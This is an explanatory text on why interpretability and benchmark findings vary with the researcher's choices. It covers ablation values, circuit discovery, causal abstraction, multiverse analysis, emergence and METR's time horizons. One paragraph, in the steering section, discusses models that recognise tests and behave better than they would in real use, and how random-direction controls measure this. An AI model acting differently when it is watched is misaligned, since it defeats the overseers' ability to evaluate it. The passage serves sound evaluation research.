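Hase and colleagues propose adding partly blanked texts to the training data. On six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and made the models much more robust to blanked inputs. The method is useful for models that have not yet been trained, but applying it to an existing model would require retraining, and the explanation would then describe a different model.

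For an existing model, a researcher can look for more natural replacements. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested seven replacement methods on the language model Gemma-2b. Three used an "editor" model to rewrite the words that an attribution method had marked as important. The other four erased those words, hid them from the model's attention, or swapped them for one of two placeholder tokens. An altered text counted as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences.

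With an instruction-tuned version of Gemma and one gradient-based attribution method, between 1% and 8% of the editors' texts were unnatural, compared with 20% for erasing words, 81% for hiding them and at least 95% for the placeholders. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also ranked the attribution methods by how many words had to change before the model changed its answer. The three editors produced similar rankings, but the rankings from the cruder replacements agreed poorly with one another.

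The agreement between the three editors is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three had learned the same rewriting task from the same kind of examples. For another version of Gemma, fine-tuned to classify texts, all seven replacements gave similar rankings. Almost none of the altered texts, even those full of placeholders, counted as unnatural by the model's own likelihoods, probably because fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to odd text. A low rate of unnatural inputs by this measure may therefore reflect the model more than the inputs.

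### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy that takes more computation, called ROAR (remove and retrain). The researcher computes attributions for every image in the training and test sets, blanks out the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on blanked images, their unfamiliarity cannot explain a loss of accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the attribution method is supposed to be. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

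In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that ROAR measures the wrong thing. An attribution method describes what one trained network uses, while ROAR tests whether any useful information remains in the data. Suppose a network recognises birds by their heads and ignores their equally distinctive tails. A correct attribution marks the head. When ROAR removes the head and retrains the network, it learns to use the tail, so accuracy stays high and the correct attribution gets a bad score.

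They also identify a problem with negative attributions, which mark evidence against a class. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so strongly negative pixels remain. Suppose a classifier treats whiskers as evidence for "cat" and against "dog". ROAR deletes the whiskers from pictures of cats but leaves them in pictures of dogs. The retrained network can then learn that visible whiskers mean "dog", and its accuracy stays high because of a clue that the test created.

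Cai and colleagues first reproduced the earlier result. With 90% of pixels removed, the plain gradient, a smoothed gradient and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal on three small image datasets. They then reversed the test by keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining on those, so higher accuracy meant a better ranking. Integrated gradients came first on all three datasets, and also in a version of the test that retrains only the final layer and runs about 100 times faster.

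They take this ranking as a sign that the new test is sound, because they expected integrated gradients to win on theoretical grounds. That reasoning is partly circular. Their test also blanks out pixels with the same value that integrated gradients uses as its reference, and the linear case shows that such a match can favour a method. Repeating the test with several fill-ins would show how much of the lead depends on this match. The lead also disappeared for one of the two large ImageNet classifiers they tested, where integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from random.

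### Replacement values in ablation

Ablation raises the same problem inside the network, where researchers commonly replace a component's activation with one of four values. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many inputs. Resampling uses its activation on another, randomly chosen input. Optimised ablation uses a constant chosen to change the network's output as little as possible.

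Two invented components show how far these can differ. Component P has an activation of 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, and the network's output equals the activation. Component Q has an activation of −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, and the output is the activation squared. The table gives the average squared change in the output after each kind of ablation.

| Replacement | What it presupposes | Effect of ablating P | Effect of ablating Q |
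|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Later layers treat 0 as "no information" | 26 | 1 |
| Mean | The average is a neutral value that later layers can handle | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled | A typical value from another input stands for not knowing this one | 2 | 0 |
| Optimised constant | Removal means losing only what no constant can supply | 1 | 0 |

With zero ablation, P looks 26 times as important as Q. Most of that is because P is always around 5, so setting it to 0 removes a constant that the later layers depend on, as well as the difference between 4 and 6. Mean ablation leaves the constant in place, and P and Q then look equally important.

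However, Q's apparent importance is an artefact. Its output is 1 whether the activation is −1 or 1, so the network uses no information from it. Its average activation is 0, a value that never occurs in normal operation, and the later layers turn it into an output that never occurs either. Resampling avoids this by using only real values, but it supplies wrong information as well as removing the right information, which is why it gives 2 for P where the mean gives 1. An optimised constant avoids both problems in this example, but it gives the smallest effect that any constant could produce, so it may understate how much the network normally depends on a component.

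Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that such choices affect results in real models. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to the word vectors or by swapping a word for a similar one, and found that the two methods could lead to different conclusions about which components mattered. They preferred swapping words because noise may put the model into states it never normally enters. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's newer results suggest the same for replacements in the input text.

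### Random directions as a control for steering

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, so the obvious counterfactual baseline is to add a different one. If h is an activation, v is the direction under test and s is the strength, then

steered activation = h + s · v/‖v‖

control activation = h + s · r/‖r‖

where r is a random direction. Both changes have length s. A large enough push in any direction can make a model incoherent or careless, and the control measures how much of the effect comes from that kind of disruption. A random direction is a null baseline, whereas a different fill-in or ablation value is an alternative specification.

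Random-direction controls matter in safety testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so researchers can suppress its representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2% of test scenarios without steering, in 9% when researchers steer against that representation, and in 6% on average when they steer along random directions of equal size. Only 3 points of the 7-point increase are then specific to the representation, so attributing the whole increase to the model's awareness of the test would overstate how much bad behaviour that awareness was hiding. If 4 of 50 random directions produce a rate of 9% or more, the Monte Carlo formula used earlier for random networks gives p = (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.098, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

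Two changes of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A direction computed from real activations tends to lie where they vary a lot. A uniformly random one mostly does not, and may barely affect the later layers. A stricter control draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their frozen decoders. Researchers can also shuffle the labels "test" and "not a test" before computing the direction, or steer with a direction for an unrelated concept such as cooking. If suppressing "cooking" raises misbehaviour as much as suppressing test awareness does, test awareness is a poor explanation for the increase.

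Some experiments remove a direction completely instead of adding a fixed amount of it:

h − (h·u)u, where u = v/‖v‖

The size of this change depends on how much of the activation lies along u. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/2,304 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.04%. If the tested direction accounts for 4%, removing it moves the activation roughly ten times as far as removing a random one. Removing the random direction will then look harmless whatever the tested direction represents. The researcher therefore has to match the size of the change, not just the length of the vector.

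### What zero importance means

Two methods can also disagree because they differ in what counts as no importance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts methods by this criterion, and its main categories are listed below.

| Kind of irrelevance | A feature has zero importance if | Method aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | On its own, it carries no information about the outcome | Mutual information screening |
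| Conditional | It adds no information once the other features are known | Knockoffs (comparison with synthetic copies of features) |
| Predictive | The best available prediction is equally good without it | Leaving one feature out and refitting |
| Functional | Changing it does not change the model's output | Integrated gradients |
| Causal | Intervening on it does not change the outcome | Causal Shapley values |

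One of their examples has two identical features, which we can picture as two thermometers that always agree. A model predicts the temperature by averaging them: f = ½x₁ + ½x₂. If both show 20 degrees and the reference is zero, integrated gradients credits each with 10. Leaving out either thermometer and refitting the model gives it an importance of zero, since the other supplies the same reading. Both results are correct, because the model uses both thermometers but could be refitted without either one. Ablation also misses A's contribution in the two-node network described earlier, where setting A to zero changes nothing because B still carries the signal.

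The opposite case is a lamp controlled by two switches, where flipping either one always changes whether the lamp is on. If the switches are set independently and each is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so that switch has zero marginal importance. Its conditional importance is high, because anyone who already knows the position of the other switch can use it to work out whether the lamp is on.

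A score of zero may also fail to show that a feature is irrelevant in the sense the method is meant to detect. Integrated gradients always gives zero to a feature the model ignores, but it can also give zero to a feature the model uses. Cai and colleagues give the example f = (x₁ − x₂)², with the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0). The two features are equal at every point on the straight path from the reference to the input, so the gradient is zero throughout and both features score zero, although the function depends on both. Moving the reference to (1, 0) gives the second feature a score of −1.

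Raskutti and colleagues also compared methods on real data, using 300 molecular measurements from 461 tumours to distinguish two types of cancer. Integrated gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probability changed abruptly at certain levels of it. Knockoffs gave no evidence that the protein added information to the other measurements. They gave a high score to one microRNA, a small regulatory molecule, although the model's average prediction hardly changed with the microRNA's level. A biologist looking for a measurement with unique information would follow up the microRNA, while someone checking what drives the model's predictions would start with beta-catenin.

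Differences in aim may not explain all of this disagreement. Many of the measurements were strongly correlated, which makes conditional importance hard to estimate from a few hundred tumours, and nobody knows the true answer for these data. Raskutti and colleagues therefore also ran the methods on artificial data generated by a mechanism they had chosen. When features came in nearly identical pairs and the outcome depended on both members of each pair, integrated gradients gave high importance to both. As expected, leaving one feature out gave none of them a high score. However, estimation errors gave irrelevant features scores of similar size, so the method could no longer distinguish redundant features from useless ones.

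## Why different analyses of one network find different circuits

Redundant components make circuits hard to interpret, just as redundant features do for importance scores. In the two-node network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, for example, A and B both copy the input X, and either can switch on the output. Three circuits (A alone, B alone, and both together) pass the usual faithfulness test, which sets every node outside the circuit to zero. Only the circuit with both nodes passes a richer test that also sets individual nodes to 0 or 1. The table gives each circuit's average error, assuming that X is 1 half the time and that the richer test weights five cases equally: no intervention, A set to 0, A set to 1, B set to 0, and B set to 1.

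| Circuit | Error in the usual test | Error in the richer test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

A preference for small circuits gives no reason to pick A over B, so in practice the choice depends on an arbitrary detail of the software. A search that removes nodes one at a time, whenever doing so preserves the output, will keep whichever of the two it tests last.

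Half the error of the circuit with only A comes from setting B to 1, as described earlier. The other half comes from setting A to 0 when X is 1, because the network still outputs 1 through B but the circuit outputs 0. Adding questions can only reduce the number of circuits that give the correct output for all of them, so a researcher cannot narrow several circuits down to one by asking fewer questions.

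The paper calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination, and its remedy is more varied interventions. Many explanations can also fit because the researcher has allowed very flexible ones, in which case the remedy is to restrict what counts as an explanation. Large networks may need both remedies. Their backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

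### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks that were not designed to be ambiguous and were small enough that the explanations fitting each one could be counted. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The researchers first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they tried to label every neuron with a logic gate (such as AND or OR) that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

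They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for the neurons that carry it out. The test here is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on a "source" input and records the neurons that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables. She then runs it on a "base" input, but overwrites those neurons with the recorded values. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs match:

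interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) = matching outputs / pairs of base and source inputs tried

Setting A to 1 while X is 0 is an intervention of this kind, because A is 1 on the other input. Such interventions are enough to choose between explanations of the two-node network, but not of the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 ways to map them onto it with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

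Some of these disagreements are slight. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another network of the same size. Two of them differ only in whether one neuron computes "first parent OR second parent" or just copies its first parent. They give different answers only when the first parent is 0 and the second is 1. No input can produce that state, because the first parent is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and the second is 1 only if both inputs are 0. A researcher could still force the parents into that state and see what the neuron does.

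Other disagreements matter more. The same neuron has three levels of activation, and its meaning depends on the cutoff used to separate 0 from 1. With a cutoff of 0.777, it indicates whether at least one input is 0, but with a cutoff of 0.987, it indicates whether the inputs differ. That is XOR itself, so on this interpretation the neuron already computes the answer to the task.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks where a search found no explanations. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

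A network trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Large language models perform far more tasks than these networks but also have far more components, so the toy results do not predict how many explanations such a model would have. Méloux and colleagues also examined one larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, but found 3,209 valid circuits there. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full network.

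They also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This is weaker evidence of false discovery than it may sound, because these networks did compute the gate and so contained some mechanism for an explanation to describe.

One response is that we don't need a single explanation if several are equally useful. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make identical predictions. The circuits in the two-node network don't make identical predictions. Someone who believed that A alone produced the output would expect ablating A to prevent it, but the output would not change.

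### Causal abstraction on random networks

The algorithm-first search rests on a theory called causal abstraction. On this theory, a network implements an algorithm if some mapping links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on one match interventions on the other. Large networks rarely store a variable in a few dedicated neurons, so researchers first transform the activations into new coordinates and make the swap there:

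new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(base activation), with the coordinates for the variable taken from φ(source activation))

The transformation φ is trained to produce a high IIA. Most researchers restrict φ to rotations, which assumes that the network stores each variable linearly, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without the restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the same task. The proof needs some further assumptions, chiefly that every layer preserves all the information in the input and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.

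The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also tested networks that don't. One task was indirect object identification, in which a language model completes text such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a small reversible neural network as φ. They got perfect IIA in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

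The flexible φ can compute what the model does not. Random layers still carry the names and their order, so φ can determine whether the order is ABAB or ABBA and store the answer in the coordinates that are swapped. When φ⁻¹ converts the result back, it can produce an activation that happens to make the random model output the right name. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed the same weakness in probes that could learn a task by themselves.

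Flexible mappings can also erase findings about trained networks. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, rotations aligned the first two layers well with the proposed algorithms but the third much less well, which looked like evidence about where the network held its intermediate results. With the flexible mapping, this difference between layers disappeared. However, one algorithm stayed at an IIA of about 50% with every mapping, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their φ.

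In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. When φ was restricted to a rotation, IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task, so a random network could serve as a null baseline for the rotation but not for the eight-layer φ. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring rotations. They advise using linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against the mapping's complexity.

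*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers a reason to restrict mappings. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm even under a very complicated mapping, because we can still use the mapping to control the network. But it argues that we usually also want an explanation to predict what the network will do with inputs we haven't tried. Its example is a child who can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces have the same expression. If she has learned a general rule for sameness, she should also be able to judge whether two arrows, each pointing up or down, match. If she can't, the general rule was the wrong explanation, even if it fitted her judgments about faces.

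Researchers can test a mapping φ without settling how networks store information by fitting it on one set of inputs and measuring interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on inputs of a different kind. Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, and their flexible mapping failed on the new names. Their main experiments tested φ on new sentences containing the same names as in training, so perfect IIA showed only that φ had learned to handle those names.

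Linearity is at best a rough substitute for this test. The paper cites an experiment in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency. But it also says the right restriction probably varies between systems and tasks, since some networks store information in curved shapes.

### Tests for a proposed circuit

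A researcher can test a candidate circuit without settling whether it is unique. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations into statistical tests. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in the circuit, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier papers. Synthetic circuits, built into a model by hand, matched these expectations, while circuits discovered in trained transformers did so to varying degrees.

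The synthetic circuits served as positive controls, showing that a good circuit can pass the tests. The discovered circuits may have fallen short because they were wrong, or because of redundancy in the network. Suppose we test localisation by ablating the whole circuit, and superfluity by ablating its parts one at a time. In the two-node network, no circuit passes both tests. A circuit with only one node fails the localisation test because the other node maintains the output, and the circuit with both nodes fails the superfluity test because removing either one changes nothing.

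In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how a circuit's score for preserving the network's behaviour depends on choices such as the type of ablation. They found that seemingly minor changes could alter the score considerably, and concluded that it reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

### Multiverse analysis

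Psychologists had already encountered this problem. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued that a researcher with enough undisclosed freedom in collecting and analysing data could present almost anything as statistically significant. This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher may make each choice for a good reason and still be more inclined to stop adjusting once the result looks right.

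In 2016 Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis as a remedy. The researcher lists every defensible option at each step, runs all the combinations and reports how the result varies. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson later added the specification curve, a chart that sorts the results and shows below each one the choices that produced it.

A multiverse analysis covers only the options its designer listed, and it gives each combination equal weight. If 70% of specifications support a conclusion, this does not mean the conclusion has a 70% chance of being true, or that 70% of researchers would reach it. Most researchers may prefer the same few options, and all the options may share a flaw.

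In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied the method to circuit discovery. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of those systems. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, would have written an incompatible one.

The study used GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, and the same name-completion task. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis. The seven choices were:

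- **Discovery objective:** the quantity by which the search ranks the model's connections (seven options).
- **Ablation:** the value that replaces an activation (seven options, including those described in the previous section).
- **Corruption:** how to alter the prompts that supply replacement values (four options).
- **Metric:** how to score a circuit (four options).
- **Threshold:** how high a circuit must score (three options).
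- **Prompt variant:** how to word the task (two options).
- **Seed:** which prompts to sample (five options).

Two of the ablation types do not use corrupted prompts, so ablation and corruption together give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations instead of 28. The grid therefore has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which Mahale did not fix, so 15,840 specifications remained. In 8,279 of these, or 52%, no circuit passed the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

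The losses differed greatly between metrics. Comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much the model's performance suffers when the circuit is removed, lost 13 of 3,960 specifications. Sufficiency, which usually measures how well the circuit performs alone, lost 3,083. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for about half the surviving claims, although the design had given it a quarter.

### The claim flip rate

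Two circuits that differ by one connection may lead to the same conclusion, so comparing raw circuits would exaggerate disagreement. Mahale used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short claim. In the main version, the claim states whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether its size is sparse, moderate or distributed, which makes nine possible claims.

The claim flip rate is the chance that two different specifications, drawn at random, lead to different claims. If *n* specifications out of *N* lead to a given claim, then

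claim flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where the sum runs over the claims. Suppose ten analysts examine a network, and six conclude that early layers do the work, three choose the middle layers and one chooses the late layers. The sum is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, and *N*(*N* − 1) is 10 × 9 = 90. The flip rate is 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since 18 of the 45 pairs of analysts agree and 27 disagree.

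The maximum flip rate depends on the number of possible claims. With nine equally common claims and many specifications, the maximum is about 89%. Coarser claims usually flip less, so flip rates from studies with different sets of claims are not directly comparable.

The rate for GPT-2 small was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from another 28%. The next table shows the rate when Mahale compares only specifications that share one of the seven choices.

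| Choice held fixed | Claim flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

Agreeing on a metric reduces disagreement most, but analysts who did so would still reach different claims more than half the time. Changing the seed has little effect, so the most common robustness check, repeating an analysis with new seeds, would have missed nearly all the instability.

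The table shows the effect of fixing one choice at a time. A standard that fixed both ablation and corruption might reduce the flip rate by more than the separate figures suggest, because the interaction between the two accounts for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 4% for ablation alone.

The study is also a single-author preprint on one small model and one task. Larger models have more places where a behaviour could be located, and Mahale does not claim to know whether their flip rate would be higher or lower. He has registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared.

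### How much of the disagreement is about size

The two most common claims may often be compatible, although Mahale describes them as contradictory because one attributes the behaviour to early layers and the other to late ones. The specifications selected circuits ranging from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same claim, and the counts imply that this was "early layers, distributed". These circuits therefore account for two-thirds of the support for the most common claim. Each contains almost a third of the model's connections, so a tiny circuit in the late layers could lie entirely inside one of them.

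The same problem affects the figure for overlap. Mahale measures overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median pair scores 4%, but a low score can come from a difference in size as well as from disagreement. A circuit of 10 connections that lies wholly inside one of 10,000 scores only 0.1%.

When Mahale removes circuit size from the claim, so that only the layers count, the flip rate falls from 73.2% to 57.3%. When he also compares only circuits with the same number of connections, it falls to 27.1%. More than half the original disagreement was therefore tied to circuit size. The rest concerns where in the model the behaviour takes place.

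That average combines very different cases. If the claim still mentions size but the comparison again includes only circuits with equal numbers of connections, the flip rate is 27.5%. Mahale breaks this figure down and also gives the rate for random circuits, each made by selecting the same number of connections at random.

| Connections | Specifications | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
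| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 34–58% | 64–73% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 or 2,000 | 692 | 51–57% | 0% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

There is no disagreement among the largest circuits, which lowers the average flip rate. Without them, the flip rate at equal size is about 45%, calculated from these figures.

The smallest circuits hardly perform the task. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and 51% is close to guessing if an answer counts as correct when the circuit scores the right name higher than the other one, as is usual for this task. These circuits may have passed the threshold because removing ten connections can damage a behaviour that those ten could not produce alone. An analyst who required a circuit to perform the task would have discarded them, so their disagreements are weak evidence about competent practice. But circuits with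 1,000 or 2,000 connections disagreed even more often, so the instability also affects larger circuits.

A further objection is that different circuits may carry out the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found when it varied the inputs to a task. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would agree almost as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

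κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.015 overall and never above 0.05 at any circuit size, so the circuits are not interchangeable in their behaviour. Low agreement is unsurprising for the smallest circuits, which are nearly guessing and so would not be expected to succeed on the same prompts. The low scores for larger, more accurate circuits are better evidence against the objection that the circuits are interchangeable.

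### Why the comparison with random circuits reversed

When Mahale pooled all the sizes, the flip rate was 67.7% for random circuits and 73.2% for discovered ones. Taken at face value, this would mean that circuit discovery gave less consistent answers than picking connections at random.

The pooled comparison was unfair even though the random circuits matched the discovered ones in size. A random selection of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 of the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so it always leads to the same claim. Circuits of that size make up 45% of the total, so about a fifth of all pairs of random circuits (0.45 × 0.45) agree whatever the model has learned.

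When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with a flip rate of 0.275 for discovered circuits and 0.423 for random ones. He concludes that discovered circuits do carry information.

The table supports this conclusion for circuits of up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, random circuits are still more stable. The equal-size average does not show this because it counts every pair once, and more than half of the pairs consist of two ten-connection circuits. Large random circuits agree only because each one touches the whole model, so their stability does not count in their favour. A better null baseline at those sizes would match the number of heads and blocks a circuit touches as well as its number of connections.

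## Benchmark results under other metrics, harnesses and statistical models

Using the same metric reduced the disagreement between Mahale's circuits more than matching any other choice did. Metrics also matter in evaluation, where they are easy to change. A researcher who has saved a model's answers can score them another way, or fit a different curve to the scores, without running the model again. Changing the harness takes more compute, because the model has to repeat the tasks, but it requires no new tasks or training. The model is the same throughout, so apart from random variation between runs, any change in the result comes from the measurement.

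### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On many benchmarks, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. If abilities really appear this way, nobody can predict them by testing smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every step is right, so

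exact-match accuracy = *p*²⁰

| Accuracy on each step | Steps right out of 20, on average | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model that gets 70% of steps right has about a 92% chance of scoring zero and appearing to have no ability.

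Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by the number of edits needed to correct each one, and the scores then improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

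Exact match is still a reasonable metric. A program with one wrong line may not run, so its user does see the success rate rise from 1% to 82%. But the rise can be predicted if *p* can, because anyone who can forecast *p* from smaller models can also forecast when exact-match accuracy will rise sharply.

Some jumps remain under smoother metrics, so the choice of metric cannot explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plots benchmark scores against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, instead of against model size. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even under continuous metrics. How abrupt the improvement looks may also depend on the choice of horizontal axis. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so an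 improvement that looks abrupt against loss may be spread over a large increase in computing power.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a chart of AI progress that depends on many such choices. The chart shows models' 50% time horizons, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for 12 hours.

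The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). The next table compares two curves that both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

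| Task length | Predicted success, β = 0.6 | Predicted success, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 29% |

The 80% horizon is 1.2 hours on the shallow curve and 3 hours on the steep one. Because each curve has only two parameters, a model's results on long tasks also affect its 80% horizon. METR (2026) points out that a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

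Failures on very easy tasks strongly influence the fit. The steep curve gives a model a 0.14% chance of failing a one-minute task, while the shallow curve gives it a 1.9% chance. The fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few such failures pull the fit towards the shallow curve.

### Changing the model of success

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) examines how much METR's estimates depend on such assumptions. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon, at just under 12 hours.

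One test replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Without the easy failures, the curve could be steeper. There were few long tasks to constrain it, and none over 30 hours, so the steeper curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the success rate. Some capped the rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional slips, and some replaced the logistic curve with another shape or used no formula. The table gives the study's main results.

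| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake that had made all curves too shallow | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
| Other curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Private tasks only | Mostly within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | Down perhaps 25–40% for Opus 4.6 |
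| Dropping the shortest tasks, or the weights that balance groups of similar tasks | Less than 10% |

One alternative statistical model, which gives every AI model the same slope, is arguably better than METR's own because it was the best at predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Calculated from METR's figures, its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 8.4 hours, 30% below the published estimate.

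The large drop on private tasks came almost entirely from leaving out five public machine-learning research tasks that METR took from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than its predecessor had. Training on the tasks could explain the improvement, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

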